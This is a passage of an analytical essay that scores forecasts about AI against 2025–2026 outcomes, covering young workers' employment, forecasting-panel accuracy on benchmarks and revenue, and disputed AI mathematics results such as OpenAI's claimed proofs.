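Marcus was right, but his threshold was so high that almost nobody expected AI to cross it. The US workforce has roughly 170 million people, so 10% would be about 17 million in a single year. A reader worried about AI and unemployment commented that even 5% to 10% would be massive. A few enthusiasts had expected much faster replacement, but Kokotajlo and his co-authors had not.

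Marcus also thought that commercial artists and voiceover actors had perhaps been hit hardest so far. A workforce-wide threshold can't test that claim, and payroll statistics leave out freelancers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study of one online freelancing platform, where writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release.

### What the November 2026 job figures can show

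US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, although economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Yet unemployment fell to 4.0%, from 4.5% a year earlier. The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026) explains that retirements and an immigration crackdown are shrinking the workforce. Economists estimate that the economy now needs zero to 40,000 new jobs a month to keep up with the working-age population, compared with more than 150,000 in 2024.

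These figures rule out mass replacement and are well short of the 8% average that would decide Grilo and Manheim's bet on 2027. The Labor Department had just removed 78,000 jobs from its counts for September and October, however, so a monthly change of 6,000 means very little and longer averages are more useful. Employers added 9,700 jobs a month in 2025 and 86,000 a month in the first ten months of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026), which attributes the weak 2025 to uncertainty over trade policy. If AI were already the main influence on total hiring, 2026 should have been the worse year, because AI improved so much.

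AI also adds jobs to these totals. Spending on data-centre construction reached an annual pace of $105 billion in October, nearly double the pace a year earlier. Construction firms added 95,000 jobs in the first ten months of 2026, after cutting 4,000 in 2025. New jobs for electricians could therefore offset lost office jobs, and the total would show neither change.

Comparing occupations avoids some of this problem. Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that this had begun before generative AI was widely used. It found no relation between an occupation's exposure to AI (how many of its tasks a language model could do or speed up) and employment or unemployment. *One chart shows AI's jobs impact* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the lab's researchers still saw no major unemployment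 from AI in June 2026 and that they likened its effect to that of the early internet.

Denmark has more detailed records. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked large surveys of chatbot use to government data on pay and hours, then compared changes over time between adopters and non-adopters. Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots, and many workers had new AI-related tasks, but neither earnings nor hours changed measurably. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, ruled out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release, even in early-career jobs. Those data end in late 2024, before coding agents were very useful, so the result is stronger evidence about chatbots than about the AI of 2026.

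### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of harm comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for US employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, then compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups with workers of the same age in the other three.

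Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the exposed jobs and rose by about 10% in the others. The shortfall is

1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.19,

so young people's employment in exposed jobs was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace. This does not mean that 19% of them lost their jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, while the rate at which young workers left their jobs fell in both the most and the least exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

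Earlier versions of the study led with declines of 13% and 16%, but those figures were adjusted for changes at each firm. By the current measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and widened by four percentage points over the next 11 months.

The gap is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, and it remains when technology firms are excluded. It is smaller in national surveys, and ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the August update, stresses that the findings describe a pattern and do not show that AI caused it.

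### Why the total barely moves

A gap of 19% can be almost invisible in national figures. Suppose that an economy has 160 million jobs, about as many as the United States, and that the affected group holds 2% of them, or 3.2 million. A 19% shortfall is then about 608,000 jobs, which lowers the total by

0.02 × 0.19 = 0.0038, or 0.38%.

That is about 14,000 jobs a month over the 43 months from November 2022 to June 2026. The Labor Department's latest revisions were almost three times as large for each month they covered. If some of these young people took other jobs, total employment would fall by even less.

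The 2% figure is only an illustration. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of ADP's sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. The affected group is therefore at most 5.7% of employment, and the loss is a little over 1%, still spread over three and a half years.

Gains elsewhere can also hide the loss within the age group itself:

0.57 × (−11%) + 0.43 × (+10%) ≈ −2%.

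The employment data for 22- to 25-year-olds alone show a small dip, so the Yale and Stanford findings can both be right.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that remote work explains much of what others attribute to AI. They analysed data on 243 million new hires, drawn from CVs, and 407 million online job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely those that people can do from home, and the rank correlation between the two measures is 0.77.

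A large difference in exposure to either AI or remote work, taken separately, predicts a fall of around five percentage points in the share of new hires who are junior. When Lambert and Schindler included both, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Remote work may explain the fall in junior hiring, because firms hire beginners partly for what they will learn, and beginners who work from home are harder to supervise and learn more slowly. The timing also seems to favour this explanation over AI. The Harvard economist David Deming said in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) makes a similar point about occupations exposed to AI. A study described in Temple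 University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026) also points to remote work and finds no consistent harm from exposure to AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the remote-work explanation with Lambert and Schindler's measure. The table covers firms with records back to 2018 and shows how much employment of 22- to 25-year-olds changed in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth.

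| Adjustment | Relative change by June 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | −18 percentage points |
| Exposure to higher interest rates | −18 |
| Remote work | −15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 |
| All three | −8, not statistically distinguishable from zero |

Remote work explains only a small part of the gap here. The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Lambert and Schindler's main outcome is the junior share of new hires up to 2025, which can fall simply because firms hire a larger number of experienced people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count the young people in work up to mid-2026. Lambert and Schindler also say their results don't rule out a strong effect of AI on the labour market.

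Adjusting for education halves the gap, which is a bigger problem for the AI explanation. Demand for young graduates might have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI might also be replacing the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a first job, in which case the adjustment would remove part of AI's effect.

New graduates had an unemployment rate of 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment also rose among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. That suggests a general slowdown in hiring, which hurts people looking for a first job most. The slowdown is probably not the whole explanation, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree.

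AI can't explain a decline that began before ChatGPT, and the pandemic's shift to remote work doesn't obviously explain why the gap kept widening in 2026. Both may have contributed. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* suggests that remote work broke junior jobs into standard computer tasks, which made them easier for AI to take over.

### Junior software engineers

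AI 2027's claim about junior programmers has held up well, at least as a description. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell 20% between late 2022 and September 2025, according to slides that Brynjolfsson and colleagues presented in January 2026. The blogger seldo, in *AI has torched the market for junior programmers*, finds a 19% fall in ADP's data and notes that the number of developers grew in every age group over 30.

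Job advertisements show a similar split between junior and senior workers across the economy. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites figures from the job site Indeed showing that US entry-level postings fell 7.5% in the year to May 2026 while senior postings rose. People with at least ten years' experience were the largest group applying for entry-level jobs, at 30% of applicants. Employers asked for AI skills in about 35% of entry-level postings, which fits the scenario, where business gurus tell job seekers to put AI on their CVs.

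The score for late 2026 is provisional because the ADP study ends in June 2026 and the November job figures do not separate junior programmers from other workers. A sudden recovery in junior programmers' employment in the second half of the year would count against AI 2027, but the national figures show no sign of one. The Straits Times' report on November describes young Americans as virtually locked out of the labour market.

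This forecast was not very bold, because employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs had already fallen by 2.8% in the year to April 2024, according to Fortune (2026), a year before AI 2027 appeared. Extending that trend would have produced much the same prediction. Most of the known fall in programmers' employment also happened more than a year before the scenario's date. AI could not yet do everything that a computer science degree teaches, so either much weaker AI was enough to disrupt hiring or something else was contributing.

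There is less evidence that people who manage AI are "making a killing". Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had adjusted hiring rather than base pay. But base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which can make up much of a senior engineer's income.

If remote work turns out to explain most of the decline in junior programmers' employment, AI 2027 will have predicted the decline correctly but for the wrong reason. For now, it deserves most of the credit for predicting the outcome and perhaps half for the cause. Narayanan's forecast fits the Danish findings best, because people's tasks changed there while their hours and pay did not. A 20% fall among young developers in under three years is fast for a theory of change over decades, but he had allowed for a few professions to be hit hard. AI 2027's success in forecasting the decline is only weak evidence against him and Marcus, since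 neither had predicted that junior programmers would be safe.

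## Forecasting panels with short and long timelines compared

Marcus, Lunt and the AI 2027 team each chose what to predict, so they could avoid questions they found hard. On a panel, forecasters all answer the same questions, so readers can directly compare the scores of those who expect advanced AI soon (short timelines) and those who expect it later (long timelines).

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed 421 people on where AI would stand at the end of 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Epoch AI analysed the results and found that half of the respondents expected "high-level machine intelligence" by 2030 and 90% by 2040. The term means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as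 bad as human extinction.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (an expert's solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, tasks from professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
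| FrontierMath, without the later Tier 4 | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts were good on benchmarks, apart from Cybench, and poor on revenue and public concern. The nearly perfect forecast of 40% for FrontierMath was partly luck, because it combined forecasts made before and after OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 24%. The median was about 30 percentage points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards.

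Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On average, 81% of these ranges contained the result for the five benchmarks, close to the intended 80%, but only 58% did for revenue.

### Accuracy by timeline

Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as well as those who expected it later. The first group's mean score was −0.014 and the second group's was +0.059. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally skilled, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 39% of the time.

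Forecasters with shorter timelines tended to expect higher benchmark scores, for example on FrontierMath. But people can also have long timelines because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to how close AI is to doing real jobs. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that advanced AI is decades away. Epoch AI describes their views of benchmarks as a crucial difference between him and Lifland, so the two could agree on every benchmark score for 2025 and still disagree about the 2030s.

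People with later forecasts for human-level machine intelligence predicted benchmarks just as well as people with earlier ones. This is a problem for an inference Lifland described in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. He noted that the respondents' median date for such intelligence was 2030 and that they had been about right on benchmarks, which would "naively" mean that it is on track for 2030.

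The tie is weak evidence about the critics of AI 2027, since the sample included few people like Narayanan. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040, so about four-fifths of the "later" group expected it between 2031 and 2040. The comparison is therefore mostly between people who think AI will overtake human workers soon and people who think it will take a few more years.

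Several people associated with AI 2027 did well individually. Of the 413 people on the leaderboard, Thomas Larsen came 16th, Kokotajlo came 41st, and their colleague Jonas Vollmer came 10th. Larsen and Kokotajlo did worst, relative to others, on RE-Bench, where they had expected faster progress. But these are only the staff who agreed to share their names, so the group's results could look better than they were.

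### Who wrote and scored the questions

The respondents were volunteers whom the AI Digest had reached mainly through its newsletter and X. Most had worked in or studied AI, but usually for five years or less. A newsletter about rapid AI progress probably attracts few readers who consider the subject overblown.

The questions also came from one side of the debate. Dean and Lifland, who helped create the survey, co-authored AI 2027, and about half of the survey concerned benchmarks related to AI research, which matter a great deal if AI is about to automate research. Someone who shared Narayanan's view might instead have asked what share of working hours involves AI, or how many firms profit from it. The two groups might have differed more on such questions.

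Lifland decided the outcomes and chose the scoring method, and for that reason stayed anonymous on the leaderboard. Some of the outcomes did require judgment:

- Respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high". In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave this question unresolved because OpenAI had changed its rating system. Epoch's later table counts it as a yes.
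- The survey materials gave 35% as the best score on Cybench, but a US government institute had already measured 45%. The outdated figure may have contributed to the low forecasts.
- In July 2025, OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks, so the scores at the start and end of the year come from different tests.

The survey also covers only one year. Its five benchmarks tend to rise together, so getting all five right is less impressive than if they were independent, and a tie between the groups on all five is less informative.

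### Patel's remark and the revenue miss

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) wrote in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that models were becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict". Epoch considers the survey results largely consistent with this, except perhaps for revenue.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Some respondents may have confused the run rate with revenue for the whole year, but of the 33 who explained their forecasts, nine clearly meant the run rate and only two clearly meant the full year. A bigger problem was the starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true combined run rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion.

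The median forecast implies that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4. Applying that growth to the correct starting figure gives about $22 billion, so the outdated starting figure explains roughly 40% of the miss. The rest comes from underestimating growth, since revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8.

This is awkward for Patel because, if revenue measures usefulness, models became useful faster than even a panel with very short timelines expected. But revenue can also grow because customers discover what existing models can do, or because investors give start-ups money to spend on AI. Epoch compared the two timeline groups only on benchmarks, so its analysis does not show which was closer on revenue.

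Patel's remark fits other measures better. Software releases increased much less than code output did, and the share of large firms reporting any effect on profit did not rise. He was right that most firms had gained little from AI by the end of 2025, but customers' spending on it was growing much faster than either side of his comparison would suggest.

The remark's claim about benchmarks is also doubtful. Except on Cybench, where progress was much faster than forecast, the results were fairly close to the median forecast of a panel that included both groups. The people with short timelines were no better at predicting the five scores.

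### Experts and superforecasters

Other panels include many more people who expect advanced AI to arrive late. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, recruits experts and "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. In 2022 it brought together 169 of them for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where they forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that resolved first.

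Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the IMO in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Each row favours the experts by a likelihood ratio of between two and four. Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65 to one, but that would be correct only if the outcomes were independent. The unexpectedly fast improvement of language models probably caused all of them, so the combined evidence is much weaker than that.

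The experts also expected AGI sooner. They gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists, while the superforecasters gave 1%. So the group with shorter timelines was more accurate about AI in this tournament, unlike in the AI Digest survey. The superforecasters were far more sceptical than almost anyone who answered that survey.

Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. A forecaster who generally expected fast technological progress would have done better on the AI questions and worse on the climate ones.

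The Forecasting Research Institute also looked for correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks, including existential ones. All were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The resolved questions included climate technology and weapons, so accuracy about AI in particular could still be related to beliefs about AI risk.

Individual participants were no more accurate than two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. This is partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, but still no better than extending the trend. AI 2027's forecasts up to the end of 2026 also mostly extend trends, so their successes may be due more to that method than to the scenario's ideas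 about what comes next.

Forecasters have underestimated benchmark progress before. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest in which professional forecasters predicted a best score of 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, far too low. They underestimated progress again in a follow-up for 2023, and AI experts did even worse, so the experts' advantage in the 2022 tournament is not a general rule. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that nobody has an empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each kind of expertise in predicting AGI.

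### The institute's newer panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In late 2025 it asked experts to predict the best AI score in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% after the survey closed.

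Progress expected to take five years came almost at once, but on a test that, as a reader pointed out, had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. Earlier models had solved one each, for a total of three different problems.

A later forecast was also too cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. In Naam's chart, the same model is at four hours, which would already exceed both forecasts.

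These panellists expect AGI later than the AI Digest's respondents do, which puts them closer to AI 2027's critics. Their median dates for AGI, if it arrives before 2100, are 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Their benchmark forecasts were too low, while those of the AI Digest's respondents, whose median date was 2030, were mostly about right. This is only weak evidence for short timelines, because the two panels answered different questions about different tests.

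The AGI dates depend on an unusual definition. Panellists forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so someone who expects the others to be slow to admit it should give a later date. The institute had already had trouble with this kind of question in its first report on the panel, where it presented forecasts of how panellists would vote on three scenarios as the probabilities of those scenarios. It corrected the wording after readers objected, according to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

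### Audits of individual forecasters

People who choose their own predictions typically err in the other direction, by expecting too much of AI. *2025 in AI predictions*, by Taylor, scores 12 predictions about 2025 from enthusiasts and sceptics. She rated one correct (Marcus's), one partly correct and the other ten false or probably false. Nine of those ten overestimated AI. One forecaster predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, but the best model reached 37.2%. The tenth, Taylor's own prediction from 2023, underestimated how well models would handle word puzzles.

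This does not contradict the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that people underestimated AI. Taylor's sample leans towards enthusiasts, as she warned, while panellists have to give a number whether or not they expect anything striking. Taylor also ignores how confident forecasters were. She marked as false a forecast that gave AI a 60% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, although a well-calibrated forecaster is wrong on about 40% of predictions made with 60% confidence.

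Cotra's record is more informative because she attached probabilities to her predictions. She came third in the AI Digest survey, although she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had "completely bombed" the revenue question by forecasting about $17 billion. In January 2026 she named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she put at about 20%. She assessed these predictions herself for Planned Obsolescence (2026) on 13 August, with two AI models doing much of the checking.

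| Field | Task at about 80% | Status | Task at about 20% | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding with 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | On track | Make a longer film good enough for a festival | Not done, but possible by December |
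| Designing games | Make a simple visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 IMO | Done | Write a paper for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

Cotra judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but her probabilities may still prove almost exactly right. She expected AI to manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of the year. By mid-August it had done three of the easier ones, with another on track, and arguably one of the harder ones. She also warned that tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI.

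Her revenue forecast looks too low again. She expected the three companies to reach a combined run rate of $110 billion in December 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic had together passed that by September, if the press reports are right.

The AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated their survey for 2026, adding questions about uplift, and closed it on 25 January. No interim report like the one from May 2025 seems to have appeared. Manifold traders, a different group from the survey's respondents, have been betting on some of the same questions. In the spring, the odds in Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026* implied a median of about 174, while Cotra had predicted 169. The highest score in September was 167, which would rise to around 172 by the end of the year at the recent pace of about 15 points a year.

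## How both sides explained surprising results afterwards

Cotra could compare the results of 2026 with probabilities she had already published. Most people in this dispute have not published probabilities, and when a result surprises them, they usually conclude that it fits what they already believed. Sometimes they are right, and forecasters should revise their explanations when they learn something. But an explanation that would fit any result equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the result is not evidence that its author was right.

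Three questions help to separate a legitimate revision from a rescue:

- Did the person write down the criterion before the result?
- Does the new explanation forbid anything?
- Does the person apply it to favourable results too?

Habryka's inversion test checks whether a forecast came true, while these questions are about what the forecaster says afterwards. A forecaster who didn't state a criterion beforehand may still have learned something, but the new explanation has to be tested against later events, which is possible only if it rules some of them out. Blaming a benchmark after a bad score and trusting it after a good one is harder to excuse.

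### Gold medals at the 2025 Olympiad

Neither Marcus's list for 2025 nor AI 2027's account of that year mentions the Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky and Christiano made the clearest forecasts, giving AI a 16% and an 8% chance of winning gold, respectively. In July, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42, the cutoff for gold. Both solved five problems and scored zero on the sixth.

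In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (2025), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis called the gold-medal results "awfully impressive". But they noted that 26 contestants had done better, and that the contest doesn't test the most important skills in mathematical research. Since neither company had explained its methods, they saw little reason to assume the methods would work on other problems. They also called it "pure fantasy" to expect software "world-class mathematicians" within a year, as Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted. By their count, AI had proved only one theorem of even middling importance by itself, in 1996.

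The critics explained after the event that success at contests is weak evidence of research ability. This explanation could still be tested, because it implied that important new theorems would not follow soon.

Before the IMO, Epoch AI had set out what the contest might show about AI. Its *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) later argued that the contest had shown little, because of bad luck with the problems. The five that the models solved were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder. Marcus and Davis mention some evidence for this. Two researchers had got an existing model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to solve the same five problems, with hints on two. Without the researchers' help, it had averaged 13 points, too few for a bronze medal. Epoch AI publishes much of the evidence for rapid progress, but it still applied its standards to a result that agreed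 with its own data.

### GPT-5 and the wall

Shortly before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Marcus republished seven predictions he had made about GPT-4 in 2022, changing little except the model's name. He expected GPT-5 to make stupid errors, reason unreliably, hallucinate and fall short of AGI. He also expected it to be "a lot better than GPT-4" and guaranteed that it would blow people's minds.

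Many users were disappointed with GPT-5, and thousands signed a petition to bring back an older model. The chance that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of the month fell from 75% to 14% within an hour on the prediction market Polymarket. Marcus, in *GPT-5 hot take*, wrote that "AGI 2027" seemed more remote by the day. Newport, in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, responded to the release by asking whether progress was ending.

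Marcus explained in *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming* that hitting a wall means making real progress in some respects while remaining "stuck in place on others". His seven predictions had already named most of these respects. But few results would count against this claim, since a model could improve enormously and still be at the wall as long as it hallucinated. Marcus said he would have been impressed by a model that lasted a week before people found "boatloads" of ridiculous errors. With so many people looking, even a much more reliable model might fail that test.

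Before the release, Marcus compared GPT-5 with GPT-4, but afterwards he compared it mainly with Grok 4, which was a month old. His optimistic forecast was right on the original comparison, because GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The step looked small partly because companies had released so many models in between. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thought models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Marcus admitted one serious mistake, thinking that OpenAI would save the name GPT-5 for something remarkable.

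Those who thought progress was still fast could reply that GPT-5 was not OpenAI's best model. Before the release, OpenAI had said in a statement, quoted in a discussion on Redwood Research's blog, that GPT-5 was coming soon but that the company would not release a model with gold-medal ability "for many months". This excuse was also testable, because it would have failed if a much stronger model had not appeared by the end of 2026.

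### Claude Mythos Preview and the trend

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed a draft announcement of Mythos. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #162* that the forecaster Peter Wildeford thought it was too early to change any forecasts. Wildeford guessed that Anthropic had mostly trained a larger model in the usual way, and said people were about to find out how much that still helped. In May, METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more, and Wildeford worried that Mythos had "broken" the graph.

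Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that 50% success is a low bar and that the graph covers only software. He had treated reliability as the main problem for years, so he did not invent the first objection to explain away the result. He added that exponential growth eventually stops, as it does for a baby that doubles its weight in four months. This is true, but it doesn't tell us when the growth will stop.

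Marcus's claim that Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on the Epoch index is more of a problem for him, because five months earlier he had written that many people would agree that scaling had reached diminishing returns. The index had been rising faster since 2024 than before, so a model near that trend is evidence against a slowdown. The two claims are consistent only if something other than scaling produced the gains, and Marcus did credit "symbolic tools" such as code interpreters and software that checks answers. If Wildeford's guess about a larger model is right, scaling produced some of the gains too.

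Marcus also made a new prediction that Mythos would score below 20%, and perhaps below 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of online jobs that an AI can complete. A higher score would count against his view that AI could replace few whole jobs.

### OpenAI's mathematics in 2026

Marcus and Davis had not expected these theorems soon, but the first came ten months after their essay, when OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. For almost 80 years, mathematicians believed that arrangements resembling square grids gave about as many pairs as possible, but the model found arrangements that give more.

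Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* described the result as the first AI proof that a top journal would probably have published if people had produced it alone. The next day, Marcus (2026) called it "clearly impressive" in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, but urged readers to check the fine print. The result did not make AI a world-class mathematician within the year Schmidt predicted, but "pure fantasy" now looks much too strong a description of his forecast.

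In the autumn, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claimed a proof that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down, with the speed or another quantity becoming infinite in a finite time. The question had been open for about 90 years and carries a $1 million prize. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reports that the work took 88 hours and 10,000 agents.

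Most of these results have a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. A proof can pass this check even if the theorem it proves is not the one people wanted. The table shows how far outsiders had verified each result, according to reports up to November 2026.

| OpenAI's claim | Announced | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| The unit distance conjecture is false | 20 May | Nine mathematicians checked the argument and published a shorter version |
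| The Navier–Stokes equations can break down | 8 September | A Lean proof exists, but it does not match the written paper |
| The local smoothing conjecture, about how waves concentrate, is true, which also settles the Kakeya conjecture | 26 October | The proof and Lean version are public; independent review had yet to finish |
| The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a limit on how fast algorithms can solve certain problems, is false | 26 October | The same; three specialists are leading the review |
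| Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, is mathematically sound | 26 October | Five physicists accepted the Lean version on 10 November; the written proof is not public |

The mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof is probably not fatal. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen of Cambridge, whose team found the mismatch, thinks the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI suggested its models might have found two different proofs.

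There was also a dispute over credit. In *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, Stan (2026) contrasted OpenAI's press call with the Lean proofs that rival mathematicians had published. But OpenAI's announcement, dated the same day, links to the paper and the code. In *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Howlett (2026) reports that OpenAI denied rumours about where the proof came from.

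OpenAI chose the Yang–Mills committee, whose members say they do not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. They checked that the Lean version, about a million lines long, states the right problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* notes that the result covers only half of the prize problem. The other half, showing that the theory predicts no massless particles, is still open.

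Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that, for each of the other two October results, its models translated the proof into Lean the day after finding it. If so, the models found both proofs without the Lean check, although OpenAI may have used such checks in training.

The models relied on earlier ideas. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues trace the crucial ones to several earlier mathematicians, "at least in retrospect". The Yang–Mills proof extends work from the 1980s by Tadeusz Balaban, and the physicist Edward Witten believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. A sceptic can cite this reliance on earlier work, but Marcus and Davis had not said in 2025 that a theorem would count only if its methods were new, and few human proofs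 would meet that standard.

Supporters of AI 2027 can't claim these results as successful predictions either, because the scenario's main checkable claims for 2026 are about programming, AI research, business and politics. Anyone who cites the proofs as evidence that AI will soon automate AI research has to explain why success on problems whose answers a computer can check should carry over to choosing good experiments.

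### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Each side could cite a different score for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of small unfamiliar games. On the day the model launched in September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. The second harness used features OpenAI had designed to manage what information the model has available during a long game. OpenAI said that Astra had saturated the test, while ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

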